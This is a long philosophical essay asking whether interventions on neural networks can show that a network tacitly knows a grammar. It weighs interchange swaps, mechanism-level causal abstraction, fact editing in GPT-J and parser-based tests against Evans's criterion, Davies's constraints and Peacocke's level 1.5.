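C does have one unit for John, which takes part in understanding all ten sentences with *a*. But this unit is not the common cause Evans wanted, because his axiom connects a word to an object. If the language had a second name for John, the same unit would serve both names, so it cannot be what constitutes knowing that *a* denotes John. In C, ten separate links connect sentences containing *a* to John, one for each predicate. C also fails Evans's test of acquisition. If it had learned every sentence except *Fa*, it would have no unit for *Fa* and would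 not understand it, even though it had learned nine other sentences containing each word.

### Changing values and changing states

The trouble with C is that an interchange intervention changes a value during a single run, while the criterion is about something that lasts between runs. If the experimenter replaces John with Harry while the network processes *Fa*, *a* leads to John again on the next run. An axiom such as "*a* denotes John" describes what lasts, which in a network means its weights and the connections between its units.

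Swaps do provide evidence about standing states. If a swap succeeds for all pairs, the weights after the swapped layer must treat Harry's value the same way whichever sentence it came from. But the swap overwrites whatever produced the value, so the result is the same whether one state produced John's value on all ten sentences or a different state produced it on each one.

Damage and revision change the lasting parts of a network. According to Wright, Evans wanted evidence of this kind. The table below shows how many sentences lose or change their interpretation in each network.

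| Change to the network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the first hidden layer | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Redirect one link from John (or from "John is bald") to Harry | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Disconnect the input unit for *a* | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two changes distinguish B from C without an alignment map. In B, the word *a* is linked to John's unit, and moving that link to Harry's unit changes what all ten sentences mean. In C, the link runs from a single sentence's unit, so moving it makes *Fa* about Harry but leaves *Ga* about John.

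The last row shows that damage can mislead too. All three networks must recognise the word *a*, as must any speaker who learns sentences by rote. A shared recognition unit is a common cause of ten performances, but it gives us no reason to prefer the compositional theory. The informative changes are those that occur after the network recognises the words and before it settles on a meaning for the whole sentence.

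Even B has no common cause for the twenty-first axiom, which covers combination. It has a hundred separate readouts, so removing one makes the network lose only one sentence. Giving every combination of a name and a predicate the opposite significance, as in Davies's example, would require changing all hundred. The swap test cannot detect this because an interchange intervention replaces only the values of variables. In the algorithm, the axiom for combination corresponds to the function that computes the answer from the object and the condition. This is a serious gap for a grammar, because its rules are largely about combination.

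### Matching mechanisms as well as variables

Constructive abstraction requires only that matching interventions give matching results. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes a stricter kind, mechanism-level causal abstraction, which also requires each function in the algorithm to have its own counterpart in the network.

Let f be the function that computes one of the algorithm's variables. Let π(f) be the piece of the network that corresponds to f, and let v be a state of the units that correspond to f's inputs. As before, τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The requirement is that

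τ(π(f)(v)) = f(τ(v)).

If we run that piece of the network and then translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we translate the input first and then apply the algorithm's function f. In B, for example, the piece that corresponds to "find the object that the name denotes" is the ten links from names to objects. Running them on the input for *a* turns on John's unit, and f also takes *a* to John.

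Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction meets this requirement exactly when the grouping of the network's units satisfies a condition on how those units are connected. The condition depends on the mathematical setting. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the grouping has to be "simple". This means that, for each variable X of the algorithm, every path in the network to X's group of units from the group for a variable other than X or its inputs must pass through the group for one of those inputs.

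B meets this condition because its object units receive links only from names, and its condition units only from predicates. C does not meet it, because a path runs from the predicate *F* through the sentence unit for *Fa* to John's unit. In the algorithm, the predicate has no part in finding the object. So C, unlike B, has no separate mechanism for interpreting names. Interchange interventions did not reveal this difference, because C passes every swap between sentences.

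This notion suits Evans's purposes better because an axiom is more like a function than a value. The first of its two drawbacks is that the condition depends on which links exist, however weak they are. In a fully connected layer, every predicate has some link to every object unit. If training leaves these links with tiny weights that never affect an answer, the network still fails the condition, although most people would say that it interprets names separately. Trained language models are also densely connected, so few would pass a literal version of the test.

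The other drawback is that one mechanism can cover many axioms. The function that finds the object stands for all ten axioms about names, and its counterpart in the network could be one state, ten states or something more complicated. An experimenter could replace the variable for the object with ten yes-or-no variables, one per name, and require a piece of the network for each. The function for combination is harder to deal with, because its counterpart in B is the whole layer of readouts, which meets the requirement even though it consists of a hundred independent parts.

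Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the interesting constructive abstractions in practice have simple groupings. For grammars, the answer would help show how often a network has a separate mechanism for each part of the rule when a swap succeeds.

### Davies's doubt about distributed networks

So far, each unit in the examples has had a clear job, which is rare in trained networks. Davies's doubt about distributed networks comes from one of the three constraints that, in Budding's account, he sets for tacit knowledge:

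- Semantic description. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- Causal systematicity. Transitions that share a pattern of meaning must have a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Causal systematicity requires one mechanism for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate. Syntactic structure requires something in the input, such as a fixed pattern of activation, that is present whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower and triggers the right mechanism.

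Davies's doubt concerns syntactic structure. In a symbolic program, the symbol for "coffee" is the same wherever it occurs, but in a distributed network, the pattern of activation for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the network processes them in the same way, so a common factor isn't guaranteed either.

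Budding replaces the shared property with a weaker constraint, nearness. A language model represents words as vectors, and words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Inputs with similar meanings need only fall in nearby regions of the vector space, from which they can reach the same mechanism.

However, the closeness of two vectors does little to guarantee that a network treats them alike. "Author" and "authors" are similar in meaning and their vectors are probably close together, but a model has to treat them differently to choose between "is" and "are". Depending on which directions its later layers use, a network can distinguish close vectors or treat distant ones alike. Even Davies's stricter version guarantees less than it seems to, since Networks A and C each use the same input unit for *a* in all ten sentences but still store the sentences separately.

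The constraint may not need weakening, because two patterns for "coffee" can differ in most directions and still agree exactly along a few. In the network that computes logical "and" with a rotation of 20 degrees, one of the rotated coordinates tracks the first input alone, although neither hidden neuron does. If DAS found such a direction for a word across many contexts, the inputs would share a physical property in Davies's original sense, even though no single neuron would carry it. This would not establish whether that property leads to one mechanism.

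### Does editing a fact reveal a common cause?

For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments in which Meng and colleagues (2022) edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model. These experiments are relevant because they change weights, which are standing states, and the change persists for all later inputs.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model stores a fact. They corrupted its activations until it no longer correctly completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored them piece by piece until the right answer came back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They suggest that such a module works like a key-value memory, in which the subject of the sentence is the key and the module returns properties of the subject, such as its location.

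They then changed the weights of one module so that the key for the Eiffel Tower would return a value that leads to "Rome". Edits of this kind scored high on both generalisation (whether the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the sentence) and specificity (whether its answers about other subjects stay the same), though neither score reached 100%. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the module acts as a causal common factor. If the model had memorised strings of words one by one, changing one string should not have changed its answers to the paraphrases.

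The evidence counts against that kind of memorisation, but it does not favour a compositional theory over a list, which was the choice Evans's criterion was meant to settle. Suppose a speaker stores Evans's hundred sentences as a hundred entries, and can reach each entry through several different phrasings. An edit to the entry for *Fa* would change the answer to every question about whether John is bald, and leave *Ga* and *Fb* as they were. Generalisation and specificity would both be perfect, even though the speaker would have no state for *a* or for *F*.

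Davies's notion of systematicity is relative to a pattern, so Budding can fairly claim a common factor for the pattern "sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is". That is evidence for tacit knowledge of a fact. An axiom for a word would have to affect sentences about many different facts, and a rule of grammar would have to affect sentences containing many different words. Budding mentions one result that goes a little further than paraphrase. After the model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The model combined the new location with something else it had learned about Berlin. A separate entry for each sentence would not explain this, but the result is still compatible with a separate entry for each fact.

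The edited module also may not be where the model normally stores the fact. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits at other locations were about as effective as edits at the one causal tracing had picked out. The experimenter optimises an edit to produce a new answer, and the edit can succeed by overriding the original state from somewhere else. Evans needed the state that explains ordinary performance. To show that a module contains that state, an experimenter would also have to remove the module's contribution and find that the old answer disappears in all the relevant sentences. Even this test might fail if the model stores the fact in more than one place, since neural networks often have several layers that do similar work.

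Budding acknowledges that the scores below 100% are a reason for caution. Some edits may have missed the common factor, or the factors for different facts may overlap, since one unit in a distributed network often takes part in several processes. An edit that missed the common factor would be an experimental failure compatible with Evans's criterion, but overlapping factors would conflict with the criterion's condition that different axioms correspond to different states.

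*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes the standard view, due to Paul Smolensky, that a classical theory of a competence describes an idealised part of what a network does. On this view, the network's behaviour roughly fits the theory, but tacit knowledge of the theory does not explain the behaviour. An edit might work in most cases because the experimenter imperfectly reached a real common factor, or because the network only approximates the theory. To choose between these explanations, we would need to look at which cases fail. If the failures cluster on particular constructions or subjects, the rule probably does not describe a single state.

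### Distributed networks and look-up tables

In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998), Schröder objected that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. By that criterion, neither has tacit knowledge, because neither has a common factor. A look-up table has a separate entry for each input, and a distributed network, as Davies sees it, has no component reserved for any particular pattern. This grouping is hard to accept, because a table uses a different part of itself for every input, while a distributed network uses nearly all of its weights for every input and can often handle inputs it was not trained on.

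Rotating the hidden layers gives a partial answer. Suppose we rotate network B's hidden layer at random and adjust the next layer to match. Every hidden unit now carries a little information about every name and every predicate, so we find no components among single units, and B looks no more systematic than a look-up table. DAS can undo the rotation, and B again scores 100%. If we rotate network A in the same way, it still scores below one third, because the limit on its score applies to every rotation. So the test can distinguish a distributed network with separable parts from a distributed look-up table, which a criterion based on single units cannot do.

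The answer is only partial because network C passes with a rotation, even though it has a separate entry for each sentence. A swap test alone would therefore class this look-up table as systematic. Also testing the effects of damaging and revising weights would correct the mistake. In a scrambled version of B, the test would change the connections from the input for *a* to the whole hidden layer. Together these connections form one lasting state, and altering them all at once would alter all ten sentences with *a*.

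Schröder proposed changing the criterion instead, and connected the new version with the idea that one physical base can underlie several dispositions. The structure of a sheet of glass makes it both transparent and brittle, and we would not look for a separate part of the glass behind each property. Similarly, one set of weights might underlie the dispositions for *a*, for *b* and for every other predicate. Schröder also held that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious, so a speaker could have a rule even if no cause corresponds to that rule alone.

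If this is right, Evans's requirement of a separate state for each axiom was too strong. But it was also his answer to Quine's problem of choosing between sets of rules that fit the same behaviour. If a single base may underlie all of a speaker's dispositions, it may equally well underlie those that the compositional theory describes and those that the list theory describes. A defender of the looser criterion would then need something other than separate causes to explain why one set of rules is the speaker's own. Different patterns of change could explain this even where the states overlap. If changing a network's weights for *a* reliably alters the ten sentences with *a* and only slightly affects the other ninety, the compositional theory predicts this result and the list theory does not. This keeps the causal part of Evans's criterion but makes the separation between states a matter of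 degree.

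## Can a grammar that describes no process be tested this way?

A competence grammar specifies which sentences are well formed and how they are structured, but not how anyone produces or parses them. It has no steps, unlike the algorithm for hierarchical equality, or the compositional theory of Evans's hundred sentences once we turn it into an algorithm that finds an object and a condition and then combines them. A causal model needs a function for each variable and an order in which to compute the variables, so anyone who wants to test a grammar must first decide what its variables are and which depend on which.

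Noam Chomsky wrote in 1965 that a generative grammar "in no sense purports to be a description of" a speaker's or listener's "actual performance" (quoted in Mallory 2024, *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*). He later compared the derivation of a sentence to a proof. Each line of a proof follows from earlier lines, but this order is not an order in time.

Treating a derivation as a process anyway puts the steps in the wrong order. Many current grammars use an operation called merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one and works outward from the most deeply embedded part of the sentence. For "What did the kitten swallow?", the derivation starts by joining "swallow" to "what", and later moves "what" to the front. But "swallow" is the last word of the sentence, so neither a listener nor a language model that processes text from left to right could begin with the derivation's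 first step.

Geiger, Harding and Icard require a computational model to have a causal reading. A Turing machine has one, with the cells of its tape as variables. They exclude recursive functions, which in their view capture which outputs go with which inputs without describing a computation. A competence grammar is harder to classify. Linguists treat two grammars as different even if they generate the same sentences, so a grammar specifies more than inputs and outputs but less than an algorithm.

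### Stabler's argument and its critics

The same gap had already been a problem in the study of people. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, examined the idea that a mental grammar governs a speaker's use of language as a program governs a computer. A machine could work this way, with a grammar stored in its memory, but Stabler found no good evidence that people do. Supporters cited explanations of comprehension and other abilities, formal properties of the rules, and language acquisition. He argued that none of this supports a stored program, and that a computational theory can explain the abilities without any explicit representation of the rules.

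In *On levels*, one of several replies published with the article, Morton (1983) agreed that a description at a higher level never entails a particular mechanism at a lower one. He added that the terms of a grammar need not be directly related to the modules that process language. If so, a network could handle a grammar's sentences perfectly without any part that corresponds to a noun phrase.

Robert May compared people to a home video game console. The console can play many games, depending on the cartridge, but its circuits rule out other uses, such as word processing. Similarly, people with much the same brain structure speak thousands of languages, but the central principles of grammar are built in. Thomas Roeper objected that a critic can take any science with a few open definitions and find endless ways to realise it physically. He wrote that linguists expect a natural fit between grammars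 and the brain, though he admitted that nobody knows what "natural" means here.

Stabler's argument is weaker against Evans than against the linguists Stabler criticised, because Evans required only that a speaker have a state that plays the role of each axiom, not that the speaker store rules explicitly. The argument does show that the usual evidence, from performance and acquisition, reveals little about procedure. Interventions on a network could support a particular procedure even where that evidence does not.

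In a later exchange, Stabler asked why the simplest grammar of a language should matter to psychology. Berwick and Weinberg (1985) answered in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar* that linguists want simple grammars because simplicity explains how children can learn a language from limited data. They thought the best theory would use one representation for learning, parsing and speaking, and that anyone who proposed separate ones should supply the evidence. This reasoning is weaker for a language model, which learns by a different method and usually from far more language than a child hears.

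In *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, Pereplyotchik (2011) argues that every psychologically plausible parser needs an internally represented grammar. He points to standard parsing programs, whose instructions look up rules in a stored grammar. But, drawing on Davies, he counts implicit representations as internal ones too, so his conclusion is compatible with much of what Stabler said. He accepts that a grammar alone does not specify how to compute a sentence's structure, which is the parser's job.

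### Two parsers for one grammar

The most direct way to test a grammar is therefore to build a parser from it and test the parser. But the same grammar allows many parsers. For example, in one small grammar, the verb agrees with the first noun even when a prepositional phrase comes between them. In its rules, the arrow means "can consist of", and "sg" and "pl" stand for singular and plural.

- S → NPsg VPsg, or NPpl VPpl
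- NPsg → the Nsg PP
- NPpl → the Npl PP
- PP → near the Nsg, or near the Npl
- Nsg → author, or senator
- Npl → authors, or senators
- VPsg → is here
- VPpl → are here

The grammar generates sixteen sentences, such as "The author near the senators is here". Each noun has four options, and the first noun determines the verb.

A bottom-up parser starts with the words and looks for rules whose right-hand sides match them. In this sentence, it classifies "author" as a singular noun and "near the senators" as a prepositional phrase. It then combines "the", the noun and the prepositional phrase into a singular subject. Finally, it classifies "is here" as a singular verb phrase and joins it with the subject to form a sentence.

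A top-down parser starts with S and predicts its parts. It first tries the rule with a singular subject and a singular verb phrase, which requires a singular noun after "the". Since "author" is singular, the prediction stands. If the noun were "authors", the parser would go back and try the plural rule. In either case, it predicts the verb's number before it reaches the prepositional phrase, then checks that phrase and after that the verb.

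To write these parsers as causal models, let the input be "the", a noun, three more words, and then "is here" or "are here". The three words are either a prepositional phrase, such as "near the senators", or the words of one in the wrong order, such as "near senators the".

| Variable | Bottom-up parser | Top-down parser |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | Number of the first noun | Same |
| Phrase | Whether the three middle words form a prepositional phrase | Same |
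| Verb | Number of the verb | Same |
| Subject | Equal to Noun if Phrase is yes, otherwise "none" | Absent |
| Expected | Absent | Equal to Noun |
| Answer | Yes if Subject equals Verb | Yes if Phrase is yes and Expected equals Verb |

Both parsers accept a string exactly when Phrase is yes and Noun equals Verb. They share these three intermediate variables, and swapping any of the three between two inputs has the same effect on both parsers' answers.

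The bottom-up parser carries the subject's number forward to the final step in Subject, while the top-down parser uses Expected. If the middle words are in order, the two variables have the same value, and swapping either one gives the same answer. This is true of all sixteen grammatical sentences and of sentences whose only fault is the wrong verb, so swaps between these sentences cannot tell the parsers apart.

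To separate them, we need a scrambled source. Let the base be "The author near the senators are here" and the source "The authors near senators the are here". Both parsers reject both strings. Now suppose we make the swap just before the final step:

- In the top-down parser, Expected becomes plural. The base's middle phrase is in order and its verb is plural, so the parser accepts.
- In the bottom-up parser, Subject becomes "none", because the source has no complete subject. The parser rejects.

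If the source begins with "The author", the top-down parser also rejects after the swap. A network that accepts with the first source and rejects with the second cannot be running this bottom-up parser, because by the final step both sources have left that parser in the same state, and no alignment map could recover the noun's number from it. The timing matters because an earlier swap, of Noun, would make both parsers accept with the first source.

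The opposite arrangement is less decisive. Suppose the base is "The author near senators the are here" and the source is "The authors near the senators is here". Swapping Subject makes the bottom-up parser accept, while swapping Expected leaves the top-down parser rejecting because the phrase is still scrambled. But swapping Phrase together with Expected makes the top-down parser accept too. A network that passed this test could therefore be running either parser, unless the experimenter had independent reason to think the swapped part was a single variable.

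The decisive swap also depends on a string that the grammar excludes, "near senators the". Such strings are rare in training data, so a language model's response to one may not reflect how it processes ordinary sentences.

### The cost of testing a parser

If a network passes the tests for one of these parsers, the result supports the grammar and the parsing procedure together, and if it fails, either could be at fault. Psycholinguists faced the same problem when they tested the derivational theory of complexity, which predicted that a sentence would be harder to process if its grammatical derivation had more steps. Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, recall that many researchers took the experiments to show that transformational grammar was only partly adequate as a model of human parsing. Berwick and Weinberg replied with a different parser,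 which followed the rules of the grammar quite directly and predicted the results correctly. The failed prediction had therefore counted against the grammar combined with the earlier parsing procedure, not against the grammar alone.

A parser also differs from its grammar in ways that no choice of procedure can remove. As Berwick and Weinberg note, people can parse some ungrammatical sentences and fail to parse some grammatical ones. If swaps fail on long, deeply nested sentences, the cause may be a limit on memory, which a competence grammar leaves out by design.

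Even a faithful parser can leave out a level of the grammar. In the transformational grammar that Berwick and Weinberg discuss, "The problem was solved" has a deep structure in which "the problem" follows "solved" as its object. It also has a later structure in which the phrase has moved to the front, leaving a silent marker called a trace. Since the trace marks the phrase's original position, a parser can recover the logical object from the later structure without computing the deep structure. A network without a variable for deep structure could therefore still be using this grammar.

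*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, follow a tree-structured procedure for natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. For each node of the tree, such as the one for the object noun phrase, the experiments looked for a place in the network where swaps matched the procedure's predictions. They focused on pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the answer. A match at one node supports a claim about how the network handles the phrase at that node in this task, but it does not show that the network follows the rest of the tree.

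### Testing only the features a grammar mentions

A more modest approach is to test a single variable that any parser for the grammar would need, such as whether the subject is plural. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) does this for filler-gap dependencies, using one yes-or-no variable for whether a filler is present. If swapping a representation from a source sentence into a base sentence succeeds, Arora and colleagues describe the representation as causally aligned with the linguistic feature that differs between the two sentences.

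The feature can also concern sentence structure. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's information about where relative clauses begin and end, and measured the effect on its choice of verb. BERT used this information in line with the rules of English, and much of it carried over between types of relative clause.

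Mallory gives a reason to look for features instead of operations. He describes a parser that Stabler later designed for a grammar based on merge. The grammar specifies which features each word needs for merge to build the right structures, and the parser uses these features without performing merge. On this interpretation, merge is a device that helps linguists work out how a speaker organises information about words. The theory therefore does not imply that an experimenter could find the operation itself in a brain or a network.

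The drawback is that many grammars can share a feature. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, including some with rules that place a verb's marker by counting. It then swapped the models' internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and measured whether each model switched to the other marker. The variable for the subject's number was the same in every case, although the rules for placing the marker differed. A successful swap would show that a model uses the subject's number to choose a marker, but not which rule it uses to place the marker.

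The small grammar has the same problem. Its variables Noun, Phrase and Verb would fit a flat grammar equally well, one that has no subject phrase and builds a plural sentence directly from "the", a plural noun, a prepositional phrase and a plural verb phrase.

### Treating the rules as joint constraints

Another approach accepts that a grammar has no order and uses a causal model without one. In the small grammar, the rule for plural sentences does not say whether the subject determines the verb or the verb determines the subject. We can write this as a cyclic model with two equations:

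subject number = verb number

verb number = subject number

The model has two solutions, one with both numbers singular and one with both plural. Setting either variable to plural makes the other plural too. This symmetry suits a grammar, which defines a set of permitted structures rather than a sequence of events.

*Causal Abstraction* allows cyclic models and shows how one can arise from an ordinary step-by-step process. Its example is bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. The paper abstracts this procedure into a cyclic model whose solutions are the sorted lists. A grammar might similarly describe the states in which a parser can stop.

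But interchange interventions are hard to extend to cyclic models. A cyclic model may have several solutions or none for a source input, so there may be no single value to copy. *Causal Abstraction* defines these interventions only for acyclic models with inputs and outputs.

Ungrammatical sentences cause a further difficulty. To represent "The author near the senators are here", we would set the subject's number to singular and the verb's to plural. Each setting replaces one of the equations, so no equation still requires the two to agree, and the model no longer marks the sentence as wrong. We could add a variable that records whether the two numbers match, but it would depend on them, which would reintroduce a definite order. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention that a cyclic system can be made acyclic by unravelling the cycle into a series of moments in time, but this also reintroduces an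 order.

Finally, this approach specifies too little about causes. Every correct sorting procedure produces a sorted list, and so would a device that looked up the answer in a table. A description of the permitted end results therefore cannot rule out Evans's rote learner.

### Matching rules to mechanisms

The fourth option is to match each rule to part of a function instead of to a variable. *Causal Abstraction* allows this through soft interventions, which replace a variable's function with another, and through a broader class called interventionals, which turn old functions into new ones. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard consider replacing a gate that checks whether two inputs are equal with one that checks whether both are true.

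Suppose we change the rule for plural sentences so that a plural subject takes a singular verb. In the bottom-up parser, we change the final step so that a plural Subject goes with a singular Verb. In the top-down parser, we change the earlier step so that a plural Noun makes Expected singular. Both parsers now accept "The authors near the senators is here" and reject the same string with "are". Each parser therefore has a step where we can change the rule, and the effect on which sentences it accepts is the same.

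This comes closer to Evans's criterion than swapping values does, because it changes something that lasts between sentences. It also depends less on the choice of parser. But two rules can still be hard to tell apart. In the small grammar, deleting either the rule for plural sentences or the rule for plural noun phrases removes the same eight sentences, the ones with a plural subject. We can distinguish the two rules only in a larger grammar, where noun phrases can also be objects. That grammar would still generate "She met the authors near the senators" without the first rule, but not without the second.

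The main drawback is practical. No source input supplies the function for a changed rule, so the experimenter has to construct the change, usually by adjusting weights until the network produces the intended outputs. The experiments on editing facts showed that such an adjustment can succeed by overriding the original mechanism from elsewhere in the network.

### What a positive result would be about

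A swap reveals only facts about the process a network carries out. If a network passed every test for the bottom-up parser, the result would primarily be about that parser. To attribute the grammar to the network as well, we would have to find something that all the grammar's parsers share and that parsers for rival grammars lack.

Intermediate values may not distinguish the small grammar from the flat one. A variable for a completed subject phrase would do so, but the top-down parser never computes one. When we swap values, a network that runs the top-down parser may therefore look just like one that runs a parser for the flat grammar.

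Changes to rules are more promising. Suppose both grammars also allow objects, and we want the prepositional phrase to come before the noun in every plural noun phrase. In the original grammar, one change to the rule for plural noun phrases does this for both subjects and objects. The flat grammar has no such rule, so it needs one change for subjects and another for objects. If a single change to a network's weights moves the prepositional phrase in both positions, and we can show that the network ordinarily uses those weights in both, we have evidence for the shared rule whichever parser the network runs.

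A parser built from the original grammar could still fail this test. Its designer might write out the noun-phrase rule separately for subjects and for objects, to avoid looking it up each time. The parser would then rely on everything the grammar states about noun phrases, but no single state would correspond to the rule. Berwick and Weinberg discuss a larger case, in which a parser works from a table of derived rules that spells out all the possible movements of phrases. They point out that such a table slows the parser down but gives the same structures.

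This parser would not tacitly know the rule by Evans's criterion. But the grammar could still be true of the parser at Peacocke's more lenient level 1.5, the subject of *When Is a Grammar Psychologically Real?* (1989).

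## Is it enough that a network draws on the information a grammar states?

Peacocke (1986) introduced level 1.5 in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*. A description at this level states the information that an algorithm draws on, but not how the system stores that information or in what order it uses it. Such a description can therefore apply to a parser with two copies of the noun-phrase rule.

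### Between the function and the algorithm

The number 1.5 refers to the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. Level 1 covers what a system computes and why, level 2 covers the algorithm and the representations it works on, and level 3 covers the physical machinery. In *Vision* (1982), Marr accepted a formula whose output depends on changes in brightness across an image as an adequate description of what the retina does. He added that a physiologist would also want to know how the retina computes it, and that a receptor chemist would hardly think the formula relevant.

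Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress the "why" in level 1, which requires looking beyond the mechanism to the tasks it must perform in its environment. But we can know why a function is worth computing without knowing which facts a system uses to compute it.

Suppose three people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 6. Ann adds them one at a time and gets 21. Ben and Cara both use the fact that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. Ben multiplies 6 by 7 and halves the result, 42. Cara halves 6 and multiplies the result, 3, by 7. Ben and Cara follow different algorithms, with different intermediate results, but draw on the same information. Ann computes the same function but may never have heard of the formula.

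The difference matters for explaining mistakes. If Ben and Cara had both learned the formula as n(n − 1)/2, they would both answer 15, while Ann would still answer 21.

### Two networks with one rule and no shared variable

Causal abstraction compares systems by their variables, so it can separate systems that level 1.5 groups together. In one imaginary language, every sentence is about whether it is raining and has three slots, each of which either contains "not" or is empty. If we write 1 for "not" and 0 for an empty slot, 110 is the sentence with "not" in the first two slots. Each "not" reverses the meaning, so of the eight possible sentences, those with an even number of "not"s affirm that it is raining, and the others deny it.

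Two networks interpret this language. Each has a component that takes two values, a and b, and returns |a − b|, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each network uses this component twice, with the same weights both times:

- The left-first network combines slots 1 and 2, then combines the result with slot 3.
- The right-first network combines slots 2 and 3, then combines the result with slot 1.

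A final value of 1 means that the sentence denies rain. On 110, the left-first network computes 0 and then 0, while the right-first network computes 1 and then 0. Both correctly classify the sentence as affirming rain, and both draw on the information that one "not" cancels another.

An algorithm that abstracts both networks can have only certain intermediate variables. After its first step, the left-first network holds one result for slots 1 and 2 and the value of slot 3, so it can no longer distinguish sentences that differ in exactly slots 1 and 2, such as 000 and 110. After its own first step, the right-first network can no longer distinguish sentences that differ in exactly slots 2 and 3, such as 110 and 101.

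Any variable that both networks hold at this point must therefore have the same value for 000, 110 and 101. It must also have that value for 011, which differs from 101 in the first two slots. These four are all the sentences that affirm rain. By the same reasoning, the four sentences that deny rain must also share one value, so the only variable the networks can share between their two steps is the answer. No alignment map can change this, because a map cannot restore a distinction that the network has already lost.

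Geiger and colleagues allow descriptions of a computation at different levels of detail. For example, Adam is a version of stochastic gradient descent that specifies a particular way of updating parameters. But the only description that covers both the left-first and right-first networks goes straight from the sentence to the answer, and it also covers a network that looks up the eight sentences in a table. In this case, causal abstraction either separates the two networks or groups them with the table, while level 1.5 groups the two together without the table.

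Re-describing variables can sometimes translate one system into another that looks different. Geiger and colleagues give an example from the hierarchical equality task. One model computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. Comparing these two values reveals whether the second pair matches, so we can translate this model into one that first computes whether each pair matches. We cannot translate the left-first network in this way because it does not preserve the result for slots 2 and 3.

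### A variable the network does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed with a variable that the network does not ordinarily use. Suppose that the four sentences in our language with at most one "not" are common, and the four with two or three are rare. A third network stores the meanings of the common sentences in a table and applies the rule only to the rare ones.

Let m be the answer from the table and r the answer from the rule. The network computes r for every sentence, but a switch t determines whether r has any effect. The switch is 0 for common sentences and 1 for rare ones. The network's output is

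max(m − t, 0) + max(r + t − 1, 0).

When t is 0, this equals m, and when t is 1, it equals r. We can call this the two-route network.

Suppose an experimenter swaps r and t together as one subspace. If the base is 000 and the source is 111, both r and t become 1, and the network switches from affirming rain to denying it. The swap gives the predicted answer for all sixteen pairs of a common base and a rare source. The experimenter might conclude that the network applies the rule to common sentences, although the swap itself activated the route that uses the rule.

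Testing common sources would reveal the mistake. The switch would stay at 0 and the network would repeat its answer to the base, even when the source had the opposite meaning.

This network is a small version of what *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* calls a "rogue" model, which has two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which embodies the knowledge that the competence theory describes. A language model could look up common phrases and apply a rule to unusual ones, so a claim about what it knows may need to specify which inputs the claim covers.

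Causal abstraction is both too strict and too lax as a test of whether a network draws on a grammar's information. It is too strict because it separates the left-first and right-first networks. It is too lax in the two-route case because of how an experimenter samples interventions, and testing all pairs would fix this. But Network C, which stores a hundred sentences separately, passes the test on every swap between sentences, so testing all pairs is not always enough.

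### Testing for a class of algorithms

*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes a competence model as specifying a class of equivalent algorithms. We could therefore attribute a grammar's information to a network if the network implements an algorithm in that class that draws on the information. The simplest test would be to try each algorithm and accept the grammar if any passes, but a grammar with many algorithms would then have many chances to pass by luck, so rival grammars would need as many attempts.

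A better test uses predictions on which the whole class agrees. Swapping the result of the first step does not yield such a prediction. If the base is 000 and the source is 100, the left-first network's output after the swap is that it is not raining, while the right-first network's output is still that it is raining.

The two networks do agree when we change the rule. In many dialects of English, two negatives can count as one, as in "I didn't see nothing". We can make the same change to our language by having the component return 1 when both inputs are 1. The left-first and right-first networks then both deny rain for 110, 101 and 011, and their other five answers stay the same.

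A test for a trained network could work as follows:

1. Use some of the sentences to find a part of the network that seems to apply the rule.
2. Disable that part and check whether ordinary performance fails where the rule should matter.
3. Restore it, then adjust only that part until the network gives the new meaning for one sentence, such as 110.
4. Check whether the other sentences change as the new rule predicts, including sentences that played no part in the earlier steps.

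The table shows how many of the eight sentences change meaning in each network.

| Network | Two "not"s count as one | The component always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 3 | 4 |
| Right-first | 3 | 4 |
| Two-route | 3 | 1 |
| Table of eight sentences | 1, after editing the entry for 110 | No such component |

The first change separates the table from the networks that use the rule. The second separates the two-route network from the others, because it still interprets the common sentences correctly without the rule.

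### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also compare classes of implementations, but do not require an explicit description of the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test makes a variant of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal representations into another's. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, and 1 if the two comparisons are indistinguishable.

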